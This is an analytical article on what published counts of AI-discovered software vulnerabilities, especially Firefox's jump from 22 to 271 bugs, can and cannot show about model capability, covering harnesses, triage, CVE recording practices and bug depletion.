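# What counts of AI-found software bugs can show about AI capability

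## What does a count of AI-found bugs measure?

Vulnerability discovery is the search for mistakes in software that an attacker could use. For decades, people did this by reading code and running automated testing tools. Systems built on large language models began doing it too around 2024, and by 2026 they were reporting flaws in browsers, operating systems and widely used open-source libraries, often with no human involved until the report arrived. The public record of vulnerabilities has also grown over this period. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) counted 89,749 new entries in the main public list for January to October 2026, compared with 39,638 for the same months of 2025.

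Companies also publish counts of the bugs their own models find, and readers compare them. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, observe that people usually frame these announcements as capability milestones, in which a stronger model found more bugs. Readers can safely infer relative capability from the counts only if the searches differed in nothing but the model. Otherwise, the fact that one Anthropic model found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser and a later one found 271 doesn't show that the later model is about twelve times better.

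### Why people turned to counts

Researchers usually compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. A benchmark is saturated, and no longer useful for comparison, when the best systems all score close to the maximum. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review by a research group that tracks AI progress, drew on about fifteen security benchmarks to assess Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had at first given only to selected organizations. Most of those benchmarks measured exploitation, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code. The closest was a private Anthropic test that mixed finding flaws with exploiting them. Epoch AI therefore looked at field evidence, the vulnerabilities that companies had recorded, but warned that a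 jump in spending could explain the rise in their number.

Some benchmarks now are hard enough to leave AI systems room to improve. In October, *Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced one built from 132 real flaws in which a program breaks its own rules, for instance by letting one user create an access token for another. The best of six systems succeeded in 23.11% of attempts overall, and in 26.52% when it could read the source code. The ranking doesn't include the newest models; in a follow-up test, all 20 attempts with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were blocked. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the same model solved 30% of the medium challenges, 39% of the hard ones and none of the top tier on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges on real systems with no planted flaws. Some of those challenges require exploiting a known flaw rather than finding a new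 one.

Field counts are still useful despite better benchmarks, because nobody can list every vulnerability in a large program. *SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a score against a list of known vulnerabilities gives no credit for a real flaw that is missing from the list. AI systems often find such flaws. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) gave AI systems the code of open-source projects with 920 past vulnerabilities and no hint of where to look. The best system, running GPT-5.4, produced a crash in 67.9% of tasks, but its repair also stopped the listed flaw in only 22.2%. Most of the time, it had apparently found and fixed a different flaw.

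Another difficulty is that a model may remember known vulnerabilities from its training data. When Yang and colleagues restored the product names and other identifying details they had removed from 20 of their tasks, the success rate on those tasks rose from 21.25% to 40.83%. A bug that nobody has reported before cannot be in the training data as a known vulnerability, and a field count includes any real bug, listed or not. But a field count has no denominator, and nobody holds the conditions steady.

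### From a suspicion to a published record

A bug is a mistake in code that makes a program behave wrongly. It is a vulnerability if someone can use it to break security. Suppose an image library reads a length from a file's header and copies that many bytes into a space that may be too small. Anyone who can get a victim to open a crafted image can then overwrite memory, so this bug is a vulnerability.

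A bug may go undetected for years despite fuzzing, the standard automated technique, which feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs and checks for crashes. If the crash requires three unusual header fields at once, random inputs may never trigger it. A language model can read the code and work out the combination. It does so inside a harness, the software that gives the model targets, instructions and tools, runs its tests and filters its reports.

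A bug can be missed before anyone writes a report. The harness may never point the model at the right file, or the model may read the right function and see nothing wrong. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) logged which functions each model inspected as it searched compiled Windows components for unknown flaws, without an answer key. Depending on the model, 47% to 89% of the 154 defective functions had a recorded inspection. Inspection was often not enough. For 77 of 110 discoveries of previously unknown flaws, some other model had inspected the same function by the same point in its budget but never reported a distinct bug there.

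If the model flags the copy operation, the result is a candidate report, which describes a suspected security defect. Most harnesses then require a proof of concept, an input that triggers the problem on demand. For the image library, this is a small malformed file that crashes the program. The type of proof required affects the count. Kim and colleagues accept only crashes of the Windows kernel and exclude hangs, which is reasonable for their targets. But the access-token flaw described above causes no crash. The server returns its ordinary success message, so a harness that accepts only crashes would discard the report.

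A count also depends on the rule for merging duplicates. Two malformed images may crash a program in different places because of the same missing check. Kim and colleagues merge reports when one minimal fix would block both. Their automated judge correctly grouped 48 reproductions of ten known bugs. Sorting the same crashes by call stack, the chain of functions running at the moment of failure, gave 20 groups, which would double the count.

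The report then goes to the maintainers, the people responsible for the software. From here on, "finding" means a report that the maintainers have accepted as a real security problem. The share they accept varies widely. Lbath and colleagues cite confirmed shares from about 5% of the reports that curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, received in 2025 to 97% at wolfSSL, an encryption library. depthfirst's *Introducing dfbench v1* (2026), a security company's account of its own benchmark, describes plausible reports that were false alarms because they depended on unlikely preconditions or because the model misread which parts of a system trust each other. The stronger models in that benchmark tended to report more and to be right less often.

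Pesoli and colleagues express this stage as a formula. If a system produces N candidate reports and a fraction π of them prove genuine, the number of findings is N × π. A system with 1,000 candidates and a 10% acceptance rate yields 100 findings, and so does one with 125 candidates and an 80% rate. The two systems look equal in a count of findings, and the first looks eight times better in a count of candidates, but people reading the reports must rule out 900 false ones from the first system and only 25 from the second.

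Maintainers may accept a bug report without fixing the bug, and some published totals count fixes. According to Lbath and colleagues, by early November 2026 maintainers had fixed 165 (about 5%) of 3,216 bugs that Anthropic had reported to them directly. For Big Sleep, Google's bug-finding system, the figure was 82 of 87. The two programs differ in their targets and in the age of their reports, so the gap is weak evidence of which system is better at finding bugs.

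The last step is the CVE record, a numbered public entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list. An authorized issuer, often the vendor or project itself, creates it. Some findings never get a record, some share one with several others, and many get one only after weeks or months. A record usually rates the harm the flaw could do, from low to critical, so a count restricted to high and critical ratings will omit our image bug if the issuer rates it medium. The record also may not say who or what found the bug. Lbath and colleagues report that only 43% of the 2026 records name any finder, and that 2,290 of those published from January to October name an AI system. That is around 2.5% of the total, which they treat as a lower bound because most records do not mention tools.

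### The expected count

A simple model of searching keeps these influences apart. Give each bug in a program a number, i. For a particular system, let rᵢ be the detection rate of bug i: the chance per unit of effort that the system finds it. Effort, E, can be runs, tokens or dollars, as long as the rate uses the same unit. If the rate stays constant, the chance that bug i is still hidden shrinks by the same proportion with every further unit of effort, and after effort E it is e^(−rᵢE). The chance that the system has found it is therefore 1 − e^(−rᵢE). Adding up these chances gives the expected number of bugs found in code that nobody has searched before:

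Σ (1 − e^(−rᵢE))

The sign Σ means "add up over all bugs". Real code has usually had earlier searches. Let sᵢ be the rate at which an earlier search found bug i and F the effort it spent, and assume that the maintainers fixed whatever it found. Bug i is still there for the new search with probability e^(−sᵢF). Finally, let qᵢ be the chance that bug i, once found, gets through all the stages above and into the particular tally that someone publishes. The expected count is then:

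C = Σ qᵢ · e^(−sᵢF) · (1 − e^(−rᵢE))

Six things can move C:

- A better model raises rᵢ for at least some bugs, which raises the count if those bugs are still there.
- A better harness also raises rᵢ, though a stricter filter on its reports can lower qᵢ and pull the count back down.
- More effort raises the count, but by less and less as the findable bugs run short.
- Earlier removal lowers the count, most of all for bugs that were easy for the earlier search.
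- Code churn changes which bugs are in the sum: new code adds some that no earlier search had a chance to remove, and deleting or rewriting old code takes some away.
- Recording raises the count when more of the bugs found reach the tally and lowers it when they go unreported or several share one entry.

The model and the harness both affect the count through the detection rate rᵢ, which appears only multiplied by the effort E. Doubling every detection rate therefore has the same effect as doubling the effort, and readers can't tell the two apart from a count unless someone also publishes how much effort the search took.

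An invented example shows how far the twelve-times kind of reasoning can go wrong. Suppose a program has 100 easy bugs, each with a detection rate of 0.1 per run, and 400 hard ones, each with a rate of 0.001, and that the count includes every bug found. An old system should find about 67 bugs in ten runs on untouched code. A new system that is twice as good on every bug should find about 94 in ten runs, only 1.4 times as many, because the old system already finds most of the easy ones. If the maintainers first fix the 67 bugs the old system found, the new system should find about 40, so the better system has the lower count. The old system, without any improvement, should find about 138 bugs on untouched code in 100 runs.

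Assuming that a new model is "twice as good on every bug" simplifies how models improve. A new model may be ten times better at finding one kind of flaw and no better at finding another, in which case no single factor describes the improvement, whatever the bug count.

The constant rate is the weakest assumption. If it held, new discoveries per unit of effort could only fall as a search went on. In the Windows experiments of Kim and colleagues, GPT-6 Sol found 22 new bugs in the second-to-last million tokens of its output and 43 in the last million. Perhaps the information it had gathered about each component made later bugs easier to find. Two other models, Grok 4.7 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, found only one and two more bugs respectively in their last million tokens, which is what the formula predicts when a search has found nearly everything it can. The formula probably suits many short,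 separate runs better than one long investigation.

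## What does Firefox's jump from 22 to 271 bugs show?

In early 2026, Anthropic searched Firefox and found 22 bugs, and then Mozilla, which develops the browser, ran a search that found 271. Firefox is a hard target because Mozilla and outside researchers have fuzzed it for years, so standard tools miss many of the remaining bugs. Both organizations described how they searched, so readers can check at least some of what changed between the two searches.

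### Two weeks with Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic says that by late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 could solve nearly every task in CyberGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities. Its researchers collected past Firefox vulnerabilities as a harder test, and the next model, Opus 4.6, reproduced a high percentage of them. Some of those may have been in its training data, so the researchers began the first search by asking the model to find new vulnerabilities in the current version of Firefox.

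Anthropic started with the JavaScript engine, which runs code from websites. After twenty minutes, the model reported a use-after-free, a mistake in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. Three researchers confirmed the bug before filing it, and by then the model had produced fifty more crashing inputs. A Mozilla researcher then encouraged Anthropic to send everything in bulk without validating each crash, including crashes it wasn't sure mattered for security. By the end, Anthropic had scanned nearly 6,000 C++ files and submitted 112 reports.

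Of these 112 reports, 22 were vulnerabilities, and Mozilla rated 14 of those high severity. The acceptance share, about 20%, is lower than for some of the programs in the previous section, but Mozilla had asked for unfiltered crashes, and VPNCentral's *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.6 helped uncover 22 Firefox vulnerabilities* lists the other 90 as additional bugs, most of which already had fixes. Most of the fixes reached users in Firefox 148 on February 24.

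### Mozilla's harness and the 271

Mozilla's May 2026 post *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes how its engineers built their own harness on top of their fuzzing infrastructure after fixing the bugs that Anthropic sent in February. They had earlier tried models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 as code reviewers, but false alarms made that approach impractical at scale. In the new harness, the model could write and run test cases, so the harness could discard suspected bugs that didn't reproduce.

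The first trials used Opus 4.6 to look for sandbox escapes. Firefox runs web page content in a sandbox, a process with few privileges, and an escape lets an attacker reach the privileged parent process. The engineers watched these sessions in a terminal and adjusted the prompts. Then they ran many jobs in parallel on temporary virtual machines, giving each job one target file. They built a pipeline around the harness to choose targets, remove duplicates, judge reports and ship fixes.

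When Mozilla got access to Claude Mythos Preview, its engineers swapped the model into this pipeline. Mozilla credits it with finding 271 bugs fixed in Firefox 150, which came out in April. Of these, 180 were rated high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. In the engineers' experience, a better model finds more potential bugs, writes better test cases and explains the problem more clearly.

Mozilla published a dozen of the reports behind its recent fixes. One concerns HTML tables. A cell with a "rowspan" of zero stretches to the end of its section of the table, and this special case bypassed a check on the cell's height. A table with more than 65,535 rows then overflowed a 16-bit field, which can't hold a larger number. Fuzzers had missed the bug for years, even though the test case is tiny. Two other bugs in the sample were 15 and 20 years old, so the search evidently found more than recent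 mistakes. The engineers call their selection "somewhat arbitrary", so we can't tell from it what a typical bug among the 271 looked like. Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, said Mozilla had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities*.

Mozilla usually gives a bug a high rating based on the symptoms of a crash, such as a use-after-free, and assumes that someone could exploit the bug with enough effort. The rating doesn't mean that anyone has a working attack. Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.6 could exploit the bugs found in Anthropic's own search. In several hundred runs, which cost about $4,000, the model produced a working exploit in only two cases, and those exploits worked only in a test environment without the browser's sandbox.

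### Where April's 423 fixes came from

The 271 bugs are among the 423 security bugs that Mozilla fixed in April 2026. It had fixed 20 to 30 a month throughout 2025 and 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026. Mozilla's breakdown for April gives exact numbers for the 271 and for the 41 reported from outside, and splits the remaining 111 roughly into thirds.

| Source of the April fixes | Bugs | Share |
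|---|---|---|
| Mozilla's pipeline with Mythos Preview, Firefox 150 | 271 | 64% |
| Mozilla's pipeline with Mythos Preview, other releases | about 37 | 9% |
| Mozilla's pipeline with other models | about 37 | 9% |
| Fuzzing and other internal techniques | about 37 | 9% |
| Outside reporters | 41 | 10% |

Mozilla's pipeline therefore accounts for roughly 345 of the 423 fixes, or about four in five. Without them, April would still have had about 78 fixes, around three times a typical month in 2025. Mozilla says outside reports had risen significantly over the preceding months. Some of those reporters may have used AI too, but the breakdown doesn't count them separately.

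The table also contains the closest thing to a comparison of models in one harness. Mythos Preview accounts for about 308 fixes, roughly eight times the 37 or so from the other models together. But Mozilla hasn't said how many runs each model got. If the engineers moved most of their machines to Mythos Preview as soon as they had it, that choice explains much of the ratio. The other models had also searched first, and the table omits any bugs they found that Mozilla fixed before April.

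### Why the public records looked so different

In April, the Firefox 150 advisory had a little over 40 CVE records rather than 271, and three of them credited Claude. Mozilla later disclosed that it had rated two-thirds of the 271 bugs high severity. Before that, SecurityWeek had reasonably inferred from the advisory that many of them were probably less severe or didn't qualify for a public record.

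The mismatch came from how Mozilla assigned CVE records. It gave each bug from an outside reporter its own record but grouped bugs it found itself into "rollup" records. Firefox 150 had three rollups, with 154, 55 and 107 bugs, or 316 in all. This is more than 271 because the rollups also included bugs that Mozilla's staff had found by fuzzing, manual inspection or with other models. The three records that credited Claude were separate from the 271 and covered bugs that Anthropic's security researchers had reported a couple of months earlier.

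Because of this practice, the 271 bugs from the second search, which Mozilla ran itself, went into three shared CVE records. Anthropic reported its 22 vulnerabilities from outside Mozilla and describes them as 22 CVEs. Someone who counted only CVE records would conclude that the later search had found about a seventh as much as the earlier one.

Anthropic and Mozilla give different baselines for 2025. Anthropic's chart of vulnerabilities reported in Firefox shows fewer than 22 in every month of that year. Mozilla's chart of fixes shows 20 to 30 a month, so 22 would be ordinary on that chart. The numbers probably differ because Mozilla counts all bug fixes, including those grouped in rollups, rather than reported vulnerabilities.

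### Firefox 158, 159 and later

Later in the year, Mozilla began publishing a separate advisory entry for each memory safety bug it finds internally. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, explain that Mozilla did this in anticipation of a possible change to the rules for CVE numbering. They also warn that CVE counts alone are "not a reliable measure of security", since vendors don't have to assign CVEs to bugs they discover themselves. Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026), dated October 13, includes a notice about the new practice.

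Firefox 159 followed on October 27 with 167 entries. News Wire's *Firefox 159 scroll-driven animations and 167 security fixes* (2026) lists 108 rated high, 52 moderate and 7 low. Compared with Firefox 150, the number of CVE records roughly quadrupled, from a little over 40 to 167, but the number of bugs fell by about half, from at least 316 to 167. Only the bug comparison uses the same unit for both releases, and it has a different problem.

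Bug counts from different Firefox releases are hard to compare because the release schedule changed. Major versions normally came out every four weeks until September, when Firefox moved to a faster schedule, which OpenNET's *Релиз Firefox 159* (2026) describes as a two-week cycle. Mozilla lists versions 158 through 161 on October 13, October 27, November 10 and November 24, with a smaller update in each week between. If Mozilla's engineers fixed a constant 200 bugs every four weeks, the count per major release would drop from 200 to 100 when the schedule changed, even with no change in the searching or the code.

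Dividing the counts by time makes them slightly easier to compare. April's 423 fixes come to about 14 a day, and the 167 in Firefox 159 come to about 12 a day over its two-week cycle. On this rough measure, Mozilla was fixing bugs almost as fast in late October as in April. The October estimate leaves out the smaller updates, which may have contained more fixes, and some bugs in any release will have waited longer than one cycle for a fix. The comparison also doesn't cover the months between April and October.

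The new practice makes bugs easier to count, but the entries still don't show how each bug was found. Of the first 20 entries in the Firefox 158 advisory, nine list "Mozilla" as the reporter, which could mean an engineer, a fuzzer or the AI pipeline running any model. Six others credit Amy Burnett of OpenAI without naming a tool. In April, readers could connect fixes to a model only because Mozilla published a separate breakdown.

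News coverage has sometimes filled this gap inaccurately. By News Wire's count, 41 of the 167 entries in Firefox 159 (about a quarter) name OpenAI staff or its tool Codex Security. TecStudio, a Brazilian technology site, attributed all 167 to OpenAI's AI in the headline of *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026), although the article itself refers to dozens.

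### The 81 bugs from GPT-6 Cyber

On November 5, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra tuned for security work, to a small group of approved customers. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) summarizes the announcement. OpenAI credits the model with finding 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities, all of which Mozilla rated high. The model also showed that 30 known bugs were more severe than earlier reports had suggested. If Mozilla raised their ratings, those 30 would add to a count of high-severity bugs even though none of them was new.

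The 81 and the 167 probably overlap, but only in part. OpenAI says Mozilla began landing fixes soon after receiving the reports, and Firefox 159 has dozens of entries that credit OpenAI. But if News Wire's count of 41 such entries is right, at least 40 of the 81 must have gone into other releases or appear under another reporter's name. Firefox 158 may include some of them, since all six entries that credit Burnett are rated high. The 41 could also include bugs that OpenAI found with something other than GPT-6 Cyber. So adding the 81 to the 167 would probably count some bugs twice, and subtracting the 81 would remove bugs that were never part of the 167.

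The gap between GPT-6 Cyber's 81 bugs and Mythos Preview's 271 doesn't show that GPT-6 Cyber is the weaker model, either. All 81 have a high rating, so the comparable figure is the 180 Mythos Preview bugs with that rating. Mozilla had also already removed hundreds of bugs from Firefox when OpenAI's researchers searched it.

### Attacks that no longer worked

Some of the models' attempts to attack Firefox added nothing to any bug count because Mozilla had already blocked the technique they used. Objects in JavaScript inherit properties from shared templates called prototypes. An attacker who alters a prototype can make other code that relies on it misbehave, a technique called prototype pollution. In recent years, several security researchers had used it to escape Firefox's sandbox. Mozilla's engineers froze the prototypes by default, so that attackers can't change them, instead of fixing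 each case separately. When the engineers read the logs of their AI harness, they saw many attempts to escape this way that the frozen prototypes had stopped.

Such a change removes a whole group of bugs from the sum in the formula for the expected count. A model that is excellent at finding prototype pollution adds none of these bugs to the count in this part of Firefox, though it might find many in a program without the protection. The engineers found the blocked attempts more rewarding than finding and fixing more bugs, but a table of fixes leaves those attempts out.

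The rules of the search can also raise the count. When the model looks for a sandbox escape, Mozilla lets it assume that an attacker already controls the sandboxed process, and lets it modify the Firefox code that runs there. An escape found this way counts as a security bug, although a real attacker would need a second bug to gain control of that process. Mozilla's reward program for outside researchers has similar rules. A project that accepted only complete attacks would report far fewer bugs from the same search.

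### Why the ratio of twelve doesn't measure the model

The published accounts make it possible to compare the conditions of the two searches, although several entries for the second are missing.

| Condition | The 22 | The 271 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview, early version |
| Harness | Anthropic's | Mozilla's, built on its fuzzing infrastructure |
| Duration | Two weeks | Not disclosed |
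| Scale | Number of runs and cost not disclosed | Parallel virtual machines; number of runs and cost not disclosed |
| Files searched | Nearly 6,000 C++ files | Selected files and functions; number not disclosed |
| Triage | Anthropic checked the first reports, then Mozilla judged them in bulk | Mozilla's pipeline and engineers |
| What the total includes | Vulnerabilities found in the two weeks | Bugs fixed in one release |

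Mozilla disclosed the model, the harness design and how it handled reports, but not how long the search with Mythos Preview took or how much computing it used. The duration alone could change the comparison. Anthropic's search found 11 vulnerabilities a week. If Mozilla's search took six weeks, it found about 45 a week, which is four times Anthropic's rate, although the total was twelve times as large.

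Mozilla's system found hundreds of real security bugs in a browser that people had already tested heavily, and Mozilla's engineers accepted and fixed them. The share of bugs rated high was 64% in the first search and 66% in the second, so trivial reports don't explain the increase. Mozilla attributes it mainly to more capable models and much better techniques for using them, but doesn't say how much each contributed. Experiments that vary the harness are a better guide to how much of the gain comes from the model.

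The ratio can't divide the credit either. When a search is far from finding everything it can, the term 1 − e^(−rᵢE) in the formula for the expected count is close to rᵢE, so the count grows almost in proportion to both the detection rate and the effort. Suppose that the new model multiplies every detection rate by m, the new harness multiplies it by h, and the effort is k times as large. If the stock of bugs and the rules for counting stay the same, the ratio of the two counts is about:

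m × h × k

For Firefox, this product would have to be 271 ÷ 22, or about 12.3. That could come from a model 12.3 times as good, with no change in harness or effort, or from a model twice as good in a harness twice as good with about three times the effort. It could even come from a model no better than Opus 4.6, if the harness doubled the detection rates and Mozilla put in about six times the effort. That last explanation is hard to believe, given what the engineers noticed when they changed models, but we can't rule it out from the two counts alone.

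The true improvement could also be more than twelvefold. If Mozilla put in only half as much effort as Anthropic, the model and the harness together would have to account for a factor of about 25. The stock of bugs also changed, because Mozilla had already fixed most of the bugs Opus 4.6 found by the time Mythos Preview began its search.

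## Do the easy bugs run out first?

Claude Opus 4.6 found the bugs that Mozilla fixed after Anthropic's search. They were probably easier for it to find than Firefox's other bugs, since any system is more likely to find bugs that are easy for it. Mythos Preview therefore started with slightly fewer bugs, which were slightly harder to find. This effect is called depletion. Later searches find less because earlier ones removed bugs, starting with the easy ones, even if nobody targeted those deliberately.

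If every bug were equally hard to find, a search would leave fewer bugs, but the remaining ones would be no harder to find than before.

### Two systems take turns

Suppose a program has 100 easy bugs, each with a detection rate of 1 per week of runs, and 900 hard ones, each with a rate of 0.01. In one week, a system has a 63% chance of finding each easy bug and a 1% chance of finding each hard one, so it should find about 63 easy bugs and 9 hard ones, or 72 in total. Easy bugs make up 10% of the bugs at the start, 88% of those found and 4% of those still hidden.

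If the maintainers fix all 72 bugs and the same system searches for another week, it should find about 32 more. That is less than half its first count, even though 93% of the original bugs were still in the code when the second search began.

A stronger system with twice the detection rate on every bug should find about 104 bugs in a week on untouched code, or 1.44 times as many as the weaker one. If it searches after the weaker system, it should find about 49, fewer than the weaker system found. If the order is reversed, the weaker system should find only about 17.

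| Situation | Weaker system finds | Stronger system finds | Stronger ÷ weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each searches untouched code | 72 | 104 | 1.44 |
| Weaker system goes first | 72 | 49 | about 0.7 |
| Stronger system goes first | 17 | 104 | about 6 |

Someone who saw only the counts could conclude that the stronger system is worse or that it is six times better, depending on which system searched first. In Firefox, the newer model searched second, so if depletion affected the ratio of 271 to 22, it made the ratio too small. The effect was probably minor, because removing 22 vulnerabilities can't have changed much in a program that still had at least 271.

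If the weaker system keeps searching and the maintainers keep fixing what it finds, it finds 72, 32, 17, 12 and 10 bugs in successive weeks. After those five weeks, 857 of the 1,000 bugs are still there, though the falling counts could suggest that the program is almost clean. If a new system that is no better on easy bugs but ten times better on hard ones then searches the program, it should find about 82 in its first week, more than the old system found in any week. So a falling count shows that one system is running out of bugs it finds easily, but the program may still have many others.

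A bug that is easy for one searcher to find can be nearly impossible for another, as with the HTML table flaw that fuzzers kept missing in Firefox. Similarly, Anthropic reported in February that Opus 4.6 found severe flaws, some of them decades old, in projects that people had fuzzed for millions of hours of computing time (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster at Finding and Exploiting*).

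Depletion is therefore strongest when both searchers find the same bugs easy. In a variant of the example, two equally good systems each find a different 100 bugs easy, and the other 800 are hard for both. After the maintainers fix the 72 bugs the first system found, the second should still find about 71.

### Bugs that stay after someone reports them

The formula for the expected count assumed that maintainers fix everything an earlier search found. If they fix only a share f of those bugs, the chance that bug i is still there is no longer e^(−sᵢF) but:

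1 − f · (1 − e^(−sᵢF))

When f is 1, this is the same as the earlier term. When f is small, nearly everything stays.

Lbath and colleagues collected figures showing that, by early November 2026, f was small for many large batches of reports. Maintainers had fixed 464 of the 1,871 bugs (25%) that Anthropic sent them after a firm had reviewed the reports, and 5% of those that Anthropic sent directly. For Patch the Planet, a program run by the security company Trail of Bits, the share was 24%. Such low shares can have causes other than AI. From 2019 to 2023, kernel developers fixed 26% of the bugs reported by syzbot, an automated fuzzer for Linux, within 90 days.

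Maintainers fix far more of the reported bugs when looking for them is part of their own work. Open-source projects build Google's fuzzing service, OSS-Fuzz, into their workflow, and 71% of its reports led to a fix within 90 days. Mozilla fixed the 271 bugs in one release. Differences in the software tested and the severity of the bugs may explain part of the gap in fix rates. Even so, bugs should run out faster in Firefox than in a small library whose volunteers have a few hundred unread reports.

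If the maintainers in the first example fix only a quarter of the 72 bugs, the same system should find about 62 in its second week instead of 32. About 30 of those 62 are bugs it already found in the first week. The second count will look depleted if the searchers compare their results with the first list and drop the repeats, because they will then publish 32, the same number as if the maintainers had fixed everything. If they have never seen the first list, they will publish 62. This is likely when the two searches come from different companies and the bug reports are private.

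### Sparse or plentiful?

How much a search depletes a program's bugs depends on how many are left for others to find. Security experts argued about this long before language models could find bugs. Schneier (2014), in *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them?*, asked whether the US government should keep the vulnerabilities it discovers for attacks on other countries or report them so vendors can fix them. He thought the answer depended on how vulnerabilities are distributed.

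If vulnerabilities are sparse, defenders can hope to find most of them, and every fix removes one that someone else may already have found. If they are plentiful, American and Chinese searchers will mostly find different ones, so fixing the ones the Americans find hardly hinders the Chinese. In a passage quoted in OODA Loop's *Vulnerabilities the search for buried treasure and the US government*, security expert Dan Geer said that removing one vulnerability from six is a real improvement, but removing one from six thousand has no detectable value.

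Schneier believed that vulnerabilities were plentiful but some were much easier to find than others. One of his examples was Heartbleed, a flaw in a widely used encryption library. Nobody reported it for two years, and then two researchers found it independently within two days. That would be very unlikely if each had found a random bug among thousands that were equally hard to find.

The invented program fits both descriptions. One week of searching removes 63% of its easy bugs, so those are sparse for the system doing the search. It removes 1% of the hard bugs, which are plentiful. The answer to Geer's question therefore depends on the searcher as well as the program.

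In 2026, practitioners disagreed about whether the surge of AI findings, which they had begun to call the "Vulnpocalypse", would pass. According to Lbath and colleagues, Heather Adkins, a security executive at Google, and some Linux kernel maintainers expected it to end once AI systems had gone through the existing code. Adkins made her case in August with a conceptual graph, which illustrates her expectation and isn't based on measurements.

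In a comment that Willison (2026) reproduced in April, Linux kernel maintainer Willy Tarreau wrote that the kernel's security list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. By the start of 2026, it was getting five to ten a day, and most were correct. People on LWN, a news site for Linux developers, discussed the hope that reports were now arriving faster than developers wrote new bugs, which would shrink the old backlog. Replying to Tarreau in *Significant raise of reports*, rgmoore (2026) found this plausible but added that developers should also use AI to check new code before merging it, or the backlog would keep refilling.

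Mozilla was also optimistic because it had found no kind of vulnerability that people could find and Mythos Preview couldn't, according to a statement that LWN (2026) reproduced in April. If that is right, a thorough sweep would leave an attacker's human experts with little that the defenders hadn't already seen. But a model that can find every kind of bug may still have a 1% chance of finding a particular one.

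Alex Gaynor, a security engineer at Anthropic, replied to the general idea in July in *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse*, arguing that surges in bug discoveries have happened before. When fuzzers that track which code they have reached became good enough, almost any program that read structured input turned out to have many flaws. In his account, each surge starts when a new technique makes everyone's earlier estimate of the remaining bugs wrong. Discoveries in the invented program also surged when a new system arrived after five quiet weeks.

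Lbath and colleagues summarize Gaynor's position as "fixing bug by bug doesn't converge", which is a bit stronger than what he wrote. He accepts that some teams patch until they are back where they were before the surge, but complains that they spend all their time patching and learn nothing from the bugs they fix.

Gaynor's alternative is to remove the cause that many bugs share. He once helped a team with an old web application of a few hundred thousand lines in which every database query was open to SQL injection, an attack that slips commands into the query. The team wrote a single safe query function instead of reviewing the queries one by one. It then moved every query to that function and added an automatic check that rejected any other way of querying the database. This fixed thousands of vulnerabilities in a week or two, and they stayed fixed. Gaynor says such a remedy exists for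 six of the ten most common causes of vulnerabilities that attackers were known to have exploited in 2025, though not for every flaw.

A fix of this kind removes bugs regardless of their detection rate, including those nobody has found. If half of the 900 hard bugs in the invented program had one cause, a single change would remove 450 of them. The weaker system removed 44 in five weeks of searching. Gaynor and the optimists could therefore both be right about the end of the surge, if developers use the findings to choose whole classes of bugs to remove.

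### What the old bugs can settle

Bugs that have been in a program for ten years or more offer a partial test, because their number grows only as younger bugs reach that age. If few findable bugs were left in old code, reports of them should be falling.

Counts of old, severe bugs were still rising in the autumn of 2026. Lbath and colleagues counted bugs rated high or critical that were at least ten years old when fixed. From July to October, these bugs appeared in public records 6 to 11 times as often per month as in 2025. The range covers four groups: the Linux kernel, Windows, open-source packages, and other software with dated releases. Lbath and colleagues see "no sign of exhaustion so far".

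Some of these bugs are very old. *The day after the zero-days* (Provos, 2026) describes a faulty comparison of signed integers in networking code that Provos added to the operating system OpenBSD in November 1998.

The rise is evidence against the view that the old code had few bugs left, at least of the kind that the new systems can find. It is much weaker evidence about when the surge will end, because both camps expect a search to turn up many old bugs at first, and they disagree about what happens afterwards. A fall would also be hard to interpret unless the amount of searching stayed the same, because people might have stopped looking. Older statistical studies by Rescorla and by Ozment and Schechter reached different conclusions about software that people searched without AI.

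The measure has several limits:

- Most of the increase followed the general rise in vulnerability records. Among the records with a known age, the share of old bugs rose by only 6 to 9 percentage points.
- Lbath and colleagues could date most of the kernel's records but only 2% to 3% of the others, and the dated ones may not be typical.
- They count a bug's age from the release that introduced it to the fix, so a bug that someone reported and nobody fixed has no age.
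- As with CVE records in general, the share due to AI is unknown.

We also can't infer from a bug's age how hard it was to find. In the formula, a bug survives an earlier search if its detection rate was low or if the search spent little effort on it. Fuzzers had years to find the bugs that Opus 4.6 found, so those bugs survived because their detection rates were low. Many kernel bugs may have survived because earlier searches spent little effort on them. The number of CVE records for flaws fixed in each kernel release rose from around 500 to nearly 2,000, according to a Phoronix report reproduced in Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release*. Most of these flaws had low priority, and many were in old or obscure drivers that few people had reason to read. A first search of neglected drivers can find many bugs even if the model isn't very capable.

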